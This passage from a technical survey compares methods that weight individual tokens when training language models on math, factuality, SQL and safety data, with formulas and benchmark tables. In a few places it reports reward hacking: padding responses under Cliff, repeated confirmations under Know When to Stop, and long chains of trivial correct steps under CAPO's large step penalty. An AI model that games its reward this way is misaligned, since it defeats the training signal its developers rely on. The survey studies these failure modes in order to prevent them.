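Even at $\lambda = 0$, responses were 18% longer than with GRPO. A finished response ends with a stop token, and in a wrong response that token always falls after the mistake and gets the full penalty. Cliff spares the tokens before the mistake, so the balance tips against stopping. By Han and colleagues' analysis, GRPO pushes toward longer responses only when correct responses are longer than wrong ones on average. Cliff does so when

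$$\frac{L_{\text{cor}}}{L_{\text{inc}}} > 1 - \bar{s}\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, $\bar{s}$ is the share of a wrong response that comes before the mistake, and $\mu$ is the share of correct responses in the group. If mistakes come halfway through and half the responses are correct, the right-hand side is 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0 at $\lambda = 1$. In the second case, every such group pushes the model to write more.

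Longer responses aren't necessarily padded, since harder problems may need more work. Han and colleagues therefore look for values of $\lambda$ at which training can't reward padding. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.3, a wrong response can't have more total advantage than a correct one of average length, however long it gets. If $\lambda$ is close to 0, extending the valid prefix of a wrong response adds no advantage. These limits are cautious, because responses were no longer at $\lambda = 0.5$ than at $\lambda = 0$.

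If a response reaches the length limit without finishing, Cliff treats all of it as wrong. Otherwise, a long response with no actual error could count as one long valid prefix. Cliff also instructs the teacher to mark the place where a response gets stuck or starts repeating itself as the mistake.

A similar loophole exists in *Know When to Stop*, whose method rewards reasoning that ends in a correct intermediate answer. A model could get more reward by repeatedly confirming the same answer, so the method reduces the reward with each consecutive confirmation.

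### Restarting from the mistake

The model can also retry from the boundary. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach mainly to train models that act over several turns, such as in a text game with household tasks or on a simulated shopping site. The model makes an attempt, reviews it using feedback from the environment, and identifies the turn where it went wrong. It also writes itself advice, then restarts from that turn with the advice in view. For training, R3L removes the advice and joins the new ending to the original opening, so the model learns to act well without the advice.

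The failed attempt and the retry share everything before the restart. R3L masks this shared prefix in both, so it gets no training signal. Shi and colleagues reason that identical text can't show which attempt was better and only adds noise to the update. In DPO the shared prefix cancels without a mask. It wouldn't in R3L, which triples the advantages of the better attempts, so a good retry would usually outweigh the failed attempt and reinforce the prefix.

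The mask helped only a little. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered the success rate in the household game from 92.8% to 91.4% and the score on grade-school math from 72.1% to 70.6%. Removing the mask made no difference on a small set of competition problems. Removing the retries, which also removes the mask, cut the grade-school math score to 56.2%. GRPO scored 47.4%, so most of R3L's advantage over it comes from having better attempts to learn from.

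Some failures have no clear first mistake. In one attempt at the household game, the model searched for a keychain for 25 steps without looking on the armchair where it was. No single action was invalid, and the cause given in the review was the lack of a systematic search. The retry started from the beginning, so there was no prefix for the mask to protect.

InT, short for intervention training, doesn't penalize the failed response at all when it uses the boundary. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single replacement for it, usually under 200 tokens long. Yang and colleagues tested these replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, by sampling new attempts from different starting points:

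| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 |
| The valid prefix | 31 |
| The valid prefix and the wrong step | 29 |
| The valid prefix and the corrected step | 80 |

The valid prefix alone did slightly worse than starting from scratch. On problems this hard, a prefix can be free of errors and still not lead to a solution, which weakens the case for rewarding it. Liu and colleagues' test on AIME25 was more encouraging, but it used easier questions and allowed many more attempts from the prefixes. The improvement here came from the corrected step, which drew on the reference solution. When the model wrote corrections without seeing the reference solution, it solved 47 problems.

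InT then applies ordinary training to the valid prefix and the corrected step, and stops there. With $t^*$ for the position of the first wrong step, $y_{<t^*}$ for the prefix and $\tilde{y}_{t^*}$ for the correction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{<t^*} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*})$$

The wrong step becomes less likely only because the correction takes some of its probability. Unlike a penalty on the wrong step, this loss specifies where the probability should go. Training on the prefix matters because the correction helps only if the model reaches the same point again. Leaving the prefix out reduced the number of problems solved after this stage from 202 to 162, out of 235.

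Yang and colleagues then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting model. They report an average of 33.7, against 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, but this average includes the training problems. On the four outside tests the averages are 34.9 and 32.0, so the gain on new problems is about 3 points. Training on whole reference solutions before the reinforcement learning gave only 21.2 on those tests, below the original model's 25.1. A short correction changes little of what the model would have written, while a solution by a person or another model can differ throughout from the model's own reasoning.

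### What to do with the tokens after the mistake

VPPO and Cliff penalize the suffix, as R3L does for failed attempts. Liu and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of the wrong step moves probability to other ways of continuing from the valid prefix, so the model explores where it has already made progress. The penalty also falls on harmless tokens after the mistake, but this does less damage than it might seem when the model writes the responses itself. The averaging argument for uniform penalties still applies in that case, because whether a later token belongs to the suffix depends on the text before it.

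Penalizing everything after the first error can discourage models from correcting their mistakes, because a response may fix that error and then fail for another reason. Cliff instructs the teacher not to flag an attempt that the student later corrects. *Know When to Stop* divides a response at every point where the model commits to an answer. It gives a positive advantage to each stretch that leads to the right answer, even if an earlier answer was wrong. Stretches that lead to a wrong answer get a penalty that grows toward the end, reaching as much as three times its starting strength.

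This division depends only on answers, not on steps. In a response that never reaches the right answer, everything before the first stated answer gets no signal, so a response with a single wrong answer at the end is hardly penalized. The method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on four math tests from 56.95 with GRPO to 57.48. Combined with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length or standard deviation, it raised the average from 58.13 to 59.45 but lowered the AIME25 score from 50.3 to 47.5.

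Ignoring the suffix makes more sense when a method would otherwise train the model to imitate it, as in Training with Annotations. InT discards the failed suffix because it no longer follows from the corrected step. It also leaves out the new, successful ending, because Yang and colleagues expected that copying one ending would make the model explore less during the later reinforcement learning. Including the successful ending cut the number of problems solved after the first stage from 202 to 111.

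The remaining option is to keep the model's predictions for the suffix close to the original model's, as Targeted Negative Training does for every unmarked token. In a reasoning task, this would teach the model to keep building on a wrong number as it did before. VPPO, Cliff and R3L omit even GRPO's general penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Shi and colleagues consider the penalty unnecessary because the stronger reward for good attempts already keeps their model from drifting.

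| Method | Data | Before the mistake | From the mistake on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | Fresh samples | Partial reward | Penalty |
| Cliff | Fresh samples | Close to neutral | Penalty |
| R3L | Fresh samples and guided retries | No signal | Penalty or reward, depending on the attempt |
| InT | Fixed | Ordinary training | One corrected step, then no signal |
| Training with Annotations | Fixed | Ordinary training | Penalty on marked spans, no signal elsewhere |
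| Targeted Negative Training | Fixed | Held to the original model | Held to the original model, without the marked tokens |

Methods that penalize the whole suffix mostly use fresh samples, while those that ignore it or hold it in place use fixed data. This division makes sense because the averaging argument doesn't hold for fixed data. The experiments don't show whether penalizing the suffix works better than ignoring it on fresh samples, since VPPO, Cliff and R3L all penalize it in failed responses.

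## Weights from classifiers, reward models and judges

Cutting at the first mistake suits a math solution, where later steps depend on earlier ones. But a factual answer can be wrong in its second sentence and right in the other five, and a rude reply may contain no single mistake. For such responses, developers can use a separate model to turn the single verdict on the response into a token mask or graded token weights. This model may be a classifier that scores each sentence or token, a reward model whose gradient shows which tokens affect its score, or a judge that lists the wrong steps. Another approach compares a model's predictions with and without a piece of information, such as an error message.

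### Classifiers for sentences and tokens

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make fewer false statements. They sampled several answers to each question, and ANAH-v2, a model that detects invented facts, labeled every sentence true or false. The answer with the highest share of true sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest share became the rejected response. Mask-DPO then counts only the true sentences of the chosen response and the false sentences of the rejected one. With $s_j$ for the $j$-th sentence, DPO's $\hat r$ for the rejected response becomes

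$$\hat r(y^-) = \beta \sum_{j:\ s_j\ \text{false}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

If both responses begin with the same true sentence, its terms cancel in the ordinary DPO loss. Mask-DPO masks only the rejected copy, so training reinforces the sentence.

The table shows the results on 177 test questions. FactScore is a separate automatic measure of the share of facts that are correct.

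| Training | True sentences | False sentences | Share true | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Plain DPO removed more than half of the false sentences but also left slightly fewer true ones. Mask-DPO's lead is 9 points when measured by ANAH-v2 but only 2 when measured by FactScore. The smaller figure is more trustworthy because ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels. On biographies, a task outside the training data, Mask-DPO raised the original model's FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per answer fell from 16.8 to 12.2. The experiments masked both the chosen and rejected responses together, so they don't show how much of the gain came from not penalizing true sentences in the rejected one.

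*TLCR* (2024) scores single tokens. GPT-4 sees a preference pair and rewrites the rejected response with as few changes as possible. The tokens it removed or replaced count as bad, the ones it put in count as good, and the rest are neutral. A 7-billion-parameter classifier learns to predict these labels, with a target of 0 for bad tokens, 1 for good ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, its output $D_t$ becomes the token's reward:

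$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

A token that the classifier gives a 10% probability of being good gets a weight of −0.8, and a neutral token gets about 0. In one answer about who runs the company Mars, the classifier gave a low score to "08" in an incorrect "2008" and high scores to the correct name that followed.

*TLCR* used these rewards in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. GPT-4 graded the resulting models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations.

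| Reward | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.90 |
| One reward per response | 4.68 |
| One reward per response, learned from GPT-4's rewrites | 4.21 |
| −1, 0 or +1 for each token | 4.89 |
| The classifier's confidence for each token | 5.04 |

Using GPT-4's rewrites with whole-response rewards lowered the score, so access to the rewrites doesn't explain the improvement. Token rewards with three fixed values account for 0.21 points of the gain over ordinary PPO, and grading them by confidence adds 0.15. The classifier agreed with held-out labels 81.4% of the time, but GPT-4 also produced those labels, so this doesn't measure how often people would agree with the classifier.

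Training with only the negative rewards did not work. Responses became shorter, because a response with fewer tokens receives fewer penalties. They became longer when training used only the positive rewards.

### Two copies with opposite preferences

The preference pairs themselves can also supply token weights, without any token labels. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, made two versions of a model, $\pi^+$, which favors good responses, and $\pi^-$, which favors bad ones. A token's weight depends on how differently the two versions predict it. With $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ for the probabilities they give to the token at position $t$, the weight is

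$$w_t = \exp\big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}(\log p_t^+ - \log p_t^-,\ -0.5,\ 1.5)\big)$$

The clamp replaces values outside the range from −0.5 to 1.5 with the nearest limit. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, so a token that looks bad gets a small weight in a chosen response and a large one in a rejected response.

In a rejected response, a token that is much more likely under $\pi^-$ than under $\pi^+$ gets a weight of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and one that is much more likely under $\pi^+$ gets $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$. A token that is equally likely under both, as tokens that serve grammar often would be, gets a weight of 1, so its penalty doesn't change. The method therefore reduces the penalty on tokens typical of good responses more than it increases the penalty on tokens typical of bad ones.

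Liu, Bai and colleagues tried three ways to make the two versions. The one that takes the least compute is to give one model two prompts, such as "You are a harmless assistant" and "You are a harmful assistant". The other two ways train two copies of the model. In one, ordinary training is used, with one copy trained on the chosen responses and the other on the rejected ones. The other uses DPO to train one copy on the original pairs and the other on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They tested the weights on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge its answers to harmful requests.

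| Weights | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74.4% |
| All equal | 74.9% |
| From two prompts | 75.9% |
| From two copies with ordinary training | 89.6% |
| From two copies trained with DPO | 96.7% |
| Random | 21% |

The equal weights are the cleanest control because they change only the weighting. The random control is harder to interpret. Liu, Bai and colleagues describe its weights as random numbers between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If that description is literal, some of the weights are negative and would reinforce parts of the rejected responses, which could explain much of the drop to 21%.

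The prompted version did better with responses the model had written itself, with 68.3% of answers safe, compared with 49.8% for DPO. Liu, Bai and colleagues attribute its weak result on the original dataset to the difference between that dataset's responses and the model's own.

### The gradient of a reward model

A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response, but its gradient contains more information. Like any language model, it first converts each token into a vector, and calculus shows how the score would change if that vector moved slightly. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* uses this to redistribute GRPO's advantage within a response. The method, DATC, computes a weight in five steps:

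1. The reward model scores the response. One backward pass gives $f_t$, the gradient of the score with respect to the vector of the token at position $t$. The reward model's own parameters stay fixed.
2. For every token $b$ in the vocabulary, with vector $W_b$, the inner product $v_t(b) = \langle f_t, W_b\rangle$ estimates how well $b$ would score at that position compared with other tokens.
3. DATC subtracts the average of these values under the trained model's probabilities $\pi_t$, which gives $C_t(b) = v_t(b) - \sum_c \pi_t(c)\,v_t(c)$.
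4. It calculates how the estimated reward would change if training raised the log-probability of the token actually sampled. The result is the token's directional credit $d_t$.
5. It combines the credit with the sign and size of the response's advantage $A$ to get the token weight.

With $\sigma$ for the scale that GRPO uses to normalize rewards, the directional credit is

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\pi_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b \pi_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Big]$$

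The second term is there because raising one token's logit changes the probabilities of all the others. A simple case makes the formula easier to read. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the sampled one has probability $p$, and the gradient estimates that it scores $\Delta$ higher than the other. The formula then reduces to

$$d_t = \frac{2p(1-p)^2\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

If the model wrote "Sydney" where "Canberra" was right, $\Delta$ and $d_t$ should both be negative. The size of the credit depends heavily on the model's confidence. At $p = 0.3$ the factor in front of $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.29, and at $p = 0.95$ it is 0.005, about 60 times smaller. DATC can therefore miss an error the model made confidently, even when the reward model detects it.

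The advantage and the weights combine as follows, for a response of $T$ tokens:

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{A d_s/\tau}}$$

In a bad response $A$ is negative, so a token with negative credit $d_t$ has a positive product $A d_t$ and gets a larger weight than a token with positive credit. In a good response the order is reversed. DATC standardizes the credits within each response, then raises the temperature $\tau$ from 1 until every weight lies between 0.25 and 4. The weights average 1, so the response's total coefficient stays the same. Because every weight is positive, no token changes from penalty to reward, and a harmless token in a bad response still gets at least a quarter of the original penalty.

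One training prompt asked which search engine fits the initials P, D and A. The response named Google, although the clues were not enough to identify an answer, and received an advantage of −2.25. DATC gave "Google" a higher weight than the words around it. Given the limits on the weights, a single token's advantage in this response could range from −0.56 to −9.

The table gives win rates in percent for DATC and GRPO on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. DATC's win rates are averages over three runs.

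| Starting model | GRPO | DATC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 |

The gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's runs, which was 1.6 points. For the Qwen base model, seven people also picked the best of four methods' answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won on 78 prompts and GRPO on 20, so the gain appears with human judges as well as automatic ones.

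Controls on the Qwen base model show that DATC's weights have to be on the right tokens. Shuffling the weights within each response reduced the win rate to 32.6%, below GRPO's 37.4%. P2T, an earlier method that also uses a reward model's gradients but doesn't account for the direction of the policy update, scored 36.4%. Keeping only the size of the gradients and discarding their direction reduced the win rate to 1.5%. A large gradient shows that a token affects the score, but not whether making that token more likely would help.

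### A judge that lists the wrong steps

A judge model can explain its verdict in words, so it is easy to ask it where a response went wrong. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used general-purpose models with 70 or 72 billion parameters to judge math solutions by models with 1 to 7 billion. The judge receives the question, a reference solution and the response with numbered steps, and lists every wrong step in one pass.

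Under CAPO's prompt, the judge should not count a step as wrong just because it uses an earlier wrong result. If a solution contains "17 × 6 = 104" and then "104 + 5 = 109", only the first step should count as wrong. CAPO can therefore avoid penalizing correct steps after a mistake, unlike methods that use a process reward model to find a single boundary between correct and incorrect steps.

With $r = 1$ for a correct final answer and $r = 0$ for a wrong one, each token's reward is

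$$R_t = C\,r - P\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,t \text{ is in a wrong step}\,]$$

Here $C$ is the reward for a correct answer and $P$ the penalty for a wrong step. Xie and colleagues set $C = 2$ and $P = 1$, which gives four possible rewards:

| | Correct step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −1 |

CAPO then subtracts the mean over all tokens in the group and divides by the standard deviation. For example, a group might have eight responses of equal length, two correct throughout and six wrong, with half the tokens of each wrong response in wrong steps. A token in a correct step of a wrong response gets an advantage of −0.11, and one in a wrong step gets −0.96. GRPO would give both −0.58. If six of the eight responses are correct, the two advantages are −1.24 and −2.14, compared with −1.73 under GRPO. On easy questions, a correct step in a wrong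 response therefore still receives most of GRPO's penalty.

The relative size of $C$ and $P$ decides how the four cases rank. At $P = 2$, a wrong step in a correct solution earns 0, the same as a correct step in a failed one. At $P = 5$, it earns −3, which is less than any correct step in a failed solution earns. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three math tests with each penalty. GRPO scored 28.8 on the same tests.

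| Step penalty $P$, with $C = 2$ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 26.2 |

With CAPO's largest penalty for wrong steps, responses grew longer and the average reward per token rose while accuracy fell. The model had learned to write long sequences of simple, correct steps that didn't lead to the answer. Models trained with a large reward for valid prefixes learned much the same behavior. CAPO doesn't directly reward correct steps, but after it subtracts the group's average, avoiding a penalty has the same effect as earning a reward.

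A judge can mark a correct step as wrong, so Xie and colleagues generated four critiques of each response and combined them. One rule counts a step as wrong only if all four critiques list it, which reduces false marks but misses more errors. The other rule requires only two. The last column of the table gives the better of the two for each model.

| Model | GRPO | Judge grades whole responses | Steps, one critique | Steps, four critiques |
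|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 13.4 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 | 34.8 |

Adding a judge that graded only whole responses made almost no difference, so the improvement seems to come from locating wrong steps. However, choosing the better rule after seeing the results inflates the scores in the last column. The GRPO baseline that CAPO beat is also weak, since the larger Qwen model scored 31.3 before reinforcement learning and 31.2 after GRPO.

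### Predictions with and without a piece of information

A response often has to pass several checks. An SQL database query, for instance, must have the right format, run without an error and return the right result. MRTPO, the method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the information behind each check to find the tokens that it concerns. The trained model rereads its response under two contexts, one that includes the information from every check and one that leaves out the information from the check in question. If the model's prediction at a token changes, the token is probably relevant to that check.

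In one of their examples, a query reads from a table called "telefone". The database has no such table, and the reference query uses "phone". MRTPO handles the check for errors as follows:

1. It adds the required format, the database's error message and the reference query to the prompt.
2. The model processes its original response after this prompt, without writing anything new, and gives its next-token probabilities at every position.
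3. The model processes the response again after the same prompt without the error message.
4. MRTPO measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are at each position. The distance is largest at "telefone", so most of the penalty for the failed run goes there.

Removing the reference query instead changes the predictions mainly at the selected column and at the condition that joins two tables, so the penalty for the wrong result falls partly on different tokens. The credit for the response's correct format goes mostly to the tags around the query.

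The distance is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $p'$ with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,m), \qquad q_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(p, p')}{\log 2}}$$

The distance $q_t$ is 0 if the information changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. Suppose the model gives "telefone" a probability of 0.9 and "phone" 0.1 without the error message, and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. The distance is then 0.63. MRTPO turns this into a weight by comparing it with the response's average distance $\bar q$:

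$$w_t = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

If the average is 0.1, "telefone" gets a weight of 3.65, and a token whose prediction doesn't change gets 0.5. MRTPO multiplies each check's advantage by that check's weights and adds the results at every token. A cap limits the total amount it can move.

The Jensen–Shannon distance measures a token's relevance rather than whether it is at fault. The distance also rises when the reference query makes the model more confident in a column it had already chosen correctly, so that column is penalized more if the model's query fails. Unlike the distance, DATC's credit has a sign, which separates correct choices like this one from mistakes.

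MRTPO can locate omissions, which human annotators could not mark in translations. If an instruction asks for quotation marks around the response and the model leaves them out, the distance is largest at the first token, where the opening quotation mark should be.

The uniform baseline is GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, adds the results and gives every token the same total. On six sets of database questions, a 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 71.55% with GDPO and 73.15% with MRTPO. Shuffling MRTPO's weights within each response lowered the average to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO, as also happened with DATC. Using one set of weights for all the checks gave 72.56%, so more than half of the gain over GDPO didn't depend on separating the checks.

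In tool calling, where the model must write a correctly formatted request to another program, the two methods' final scores were close. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 79.3% accuracy on one set of tests with GDPO and 80.1% with MRTPO. But after only 10 training steps, the model trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. Zhai, Wang and colleagues explain that the format check concerns a few tags, which get only a small share of the signal when every token has the same weight.

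### What the extra model costs

The cost depends mostly on whether training already uses the model that supplies the weights.

| Method | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO | A classifier labels every sentence before training | Not given |
| TLCR | GPT-4 rewrites responses, then a 7-billion-parameter classifier trains on them | Not given |
| TIS-DPO | Two more copies of the model to train | About 3 times the computing of DPO |
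| DATC | One backward pass through the reward model | 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time |
| CAPO | A judge with 70 or 72 billion parameters | Not given |
| MRTPO | Extra passes through the trained model | 10% to 20% longer training steps |

Liu, Bai and colleagues gave plain DPO the same amount of compute as TIS-DPO by training it for three passes through the data. This raised its share of safe responses to only 79.8%, compared with 96.7% for TIS-DPO.

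CAPO probably uses the most compute during training. It samples 16 responses to each question, and the judge generates four critiques of each response, or 64 per question. Generating only one critique per response reduces this to 16. The larger Qwen model still got nearly all of the improvement with one critique, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model performed worse than it did with GRPO.

DATC adds little computation because GRPO already runs a reward model to score each response. But DATC needs that model's gradients, so unlike CAPO, it could not use a judge that developers can reach only through a company's online service. The reward model must also split text into the same tokens as the model in training. MRTPO needs no second model, but it does need a check whose basis can be written out as text, so it cannot locate tokens for a reward such as response length. It also skips any check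 on which every response in the group scored the same, because the advantage is then zero. This left only 12% to 21% of the pairs of response and check to reread.

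## Weights from conflict with good responses

Some methods estimate how much penalizing a token in a bad response would lower the probability of good responses. If the estimate is high, they reduce the penalty, whether or not the token is wrong. Unlike classifiers and judge models, they don't estimate whether the token is at fault, so they need no error labels or second model. They only need good responses for comparison. A DPO pair always contains one, and a GRPO group usually does.

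### The negative token hidden reward

Deng and colleagues, who measured how penalties on wrong answers hold back right ones, turned the theorem behind that work into a score for single tokens, the negative token hidden reward. It builds on the last-layer approximation, in which a penalty at one position affects another position more when their hidden states and prediction errors are similar. For the token at position $B$ of a wrong response, the score adds up this effect over every position $A$ in the group's correct responses:

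$$s_B = \sum_{A\ \text{in correct responses}} \langle h_A, h_B\rangle\,\langle e_A - \pi_A,\; e_B - \pi_B\rangle$$

A high score means that penalizing the token would make the correct responses less likely. A negative score means that the penalty would help them. Training then changes GRPO as follows:

1. Score every token in the wrong responses.
2. Score the tokens in the correct responses with the same formula and average the scores within each response. The lowest of these averages is the threshold.
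3. If a token in a wrong response scores above the threshold, multiply its advantage by $\eta = 2\,|0.5 - q|$, where $q$ is the share of correct responses in the group.
4. Leave the other tokens' penalties unchanged.

If four of eight responses are correct, $\eta$ is 0 and the high-scoring tokens get no penalty. They get half the penalty if two or six responses are correct, and three quarters if one is. Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty less on hard questions because one or two correct responses may be too few to select the right tokens.

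In one example, the question is how many numbers are in both the set of primes below 30 and the set of positive odd numbers, and the answer is 9. A wrong response lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8. The words "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in this response get high scores. In a second example, about the graph of a quadratic function, the correct steps score high and the words in the mistaken step score low. A third response has the right answer in the wrong format, and the answer scores high.

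Sparing a token can also make it more likely, if a right response shares it. *DaGRPO* (2025) argues that when the updates to text shared by a right and a wrong response nearly cancel, the model gets no signal to learn useful structure such as reasoning templates. Reducing the penalty from the wrong response lets the reward from the right one outweigh it.

The scores take little time to compute, about 22 of the 522 seconds in a training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO already runs the model over each response, and that pass produces the hidden states.

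### Likelihood and benchmark results

Deng and colleagues repeated their single-update test with two variants of GRPO. One removed the penalty from the high-scoring tokens, and the other removed it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Removing it from the high-scoring tokens raised the likelihood of the correct responses more than plain GRPO did on every question, while removing it from random tokens helped only modestly. The score therefore identifies the tokens whose penalties most reduce the likelihood of the correct responses. The test doesn't show that these tokens are harmless, because the score was designed to predict this change in likelihood.

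The table shows average scores on five math tests. The last column leaves out the two small tests, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC with 40.

| Model | GRPO | With the score | Change | Change on the three larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.72 | 12.66 | +0.94 | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.96 | 28.48 | +1.52 | +0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training questions | 37.80 | 39.60 | +1.80 | −0.90 |
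| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 | +2.42 | −1.23 |

All five averages rose, but the small tests account for much of the gain. The models gave one answer per problem, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. One AIME problem moves that test's score by 3.3 points and the five-test average by 0.67, and the math model's average rose by only 0.80, from 41.14 to 41.94. The 3-billion-parameter model solved one more AIME problem and five more AMC problems than it did with GRPO. Those six problems add 3.2 points to its average, more than its total gain, and its average on the larger tests fell.

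Deng and colleagues also applied the reduction $\eta$ to every token of the wrong responses. The math model then scored 40.00, below GRPO, which suggests that weaker penalties alone don't explain the gain. This comparison is fragile too, since the drop comes entirely from three AMC problems.

The size of the reduction affects scores about as much as the method itself. The math model scored 42.66 with $\eta = 1 - q$, which spares tokens more on easy questions, and 40.60 with $\eta = q$. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with $\eta = q$, scoring 36.54 compared with 34.68 for $\eta = 1 - q$.

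### Comparing hidden states alone

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, use a similar criterion but leave out the prediction errors. For each question, their method collects hidden states from the correct responses and finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. It then measures how much of each hidden state in a wrong response lies outside those directions:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert (I - P)\,x_t \rVert^2$$

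Here $x_t$ is the hidden state after normalization, $d$ is its length and $P$ projects it onto the 64 directions. A small $R_t$ means the hidden state resembles those in correct responses, and the token gets a low weight. Using 64 directions is a compromise. With 8, the method penalized too much shared content. With 128 or more, the directions also covered content specific to the errors, and many tokens got similarly low weights.

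ResRL also cuts the advantages of correct responses to a tenth. The fairest baseline is therefore negative sample reinforcement, which makes the same cut but penalizes wrong responses uniformly. The table gives average accuracy on six math tests, with 16 sampled answers per question.

| Model | GRPO | Negative sample reinforcement | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
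| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

These gains are more reliable than those from greedy decoding, because averaging over 16 answers per question removes some of the luck. But the criterion can give too little weight to the token that introduces a mistake. In Lin and colleagues' derivation, a token's hidden state is the one the model uses to predict that token, so it encodes only the preceding text. After "The capital of Australia is", that state is the same whether the next word is "Canberra" or "Sydney". If a correct response contains the same opening, "Sydney" will tend to get a low weight. Later tokens, whose hidden states do encode the mistake, can get a larger penalty than "Sydney".

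The prediction errors in Deng and colleagues' score solve this problem. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1, the inner product of the prediction errors for "Canberra" and "Sydney" is −0.45, which counts in favor of penalizing "Sydney".

### GAW-PO

In a fixed dataset, harmless tokens need protection more, because the averaging argument for uniform penalties doesn't apply. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, bring the idea to DPO. Their method computes a weight for every rejected token before training:

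1. Compute the gradient of each chosen response, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently would contribute almost nothing, so the method scales them up.
2. Average these gradients over all the pairs in the dataset.
3. Take the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of its own chosen response, and with the average. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$.
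4. Turn the scores into weights:

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

DPO then multiplies each rejected token's term by $w_t$ and leaves the chosen response unweighted. The formula divides by the largest score in the response, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a token that conflicts completely with the chosen response loses more than a quarter of its penalty. The average weight was 0.489, so the method also roughly halves the total coefficient on the rejected response.

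Unlike the negative token hidden reward, these gradients pass through all the model's layers. Computing them for all 7 billion parameters would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues add about 160 million parameters to the model and compute gradients only for those. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. Developers can reuse the weights in later runs on the same data, but for a single run the method takes about two and a half times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

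In one training pair, the prompt asks for a list of drug combinations in the JSON data format, with no other text. The rejected response puts code formatting marks around the list and invents a combination involving "ASS1", which is a gene. The opening mark and "ASS" get high weights, while the "1" that completes the name gets a low one. The span loss in Training with Annotations similarly acts mostly on "dis" in "disguise". In another rejected response, about the chemistry of oxides, "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong.

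### What explains GAW-PO's gains

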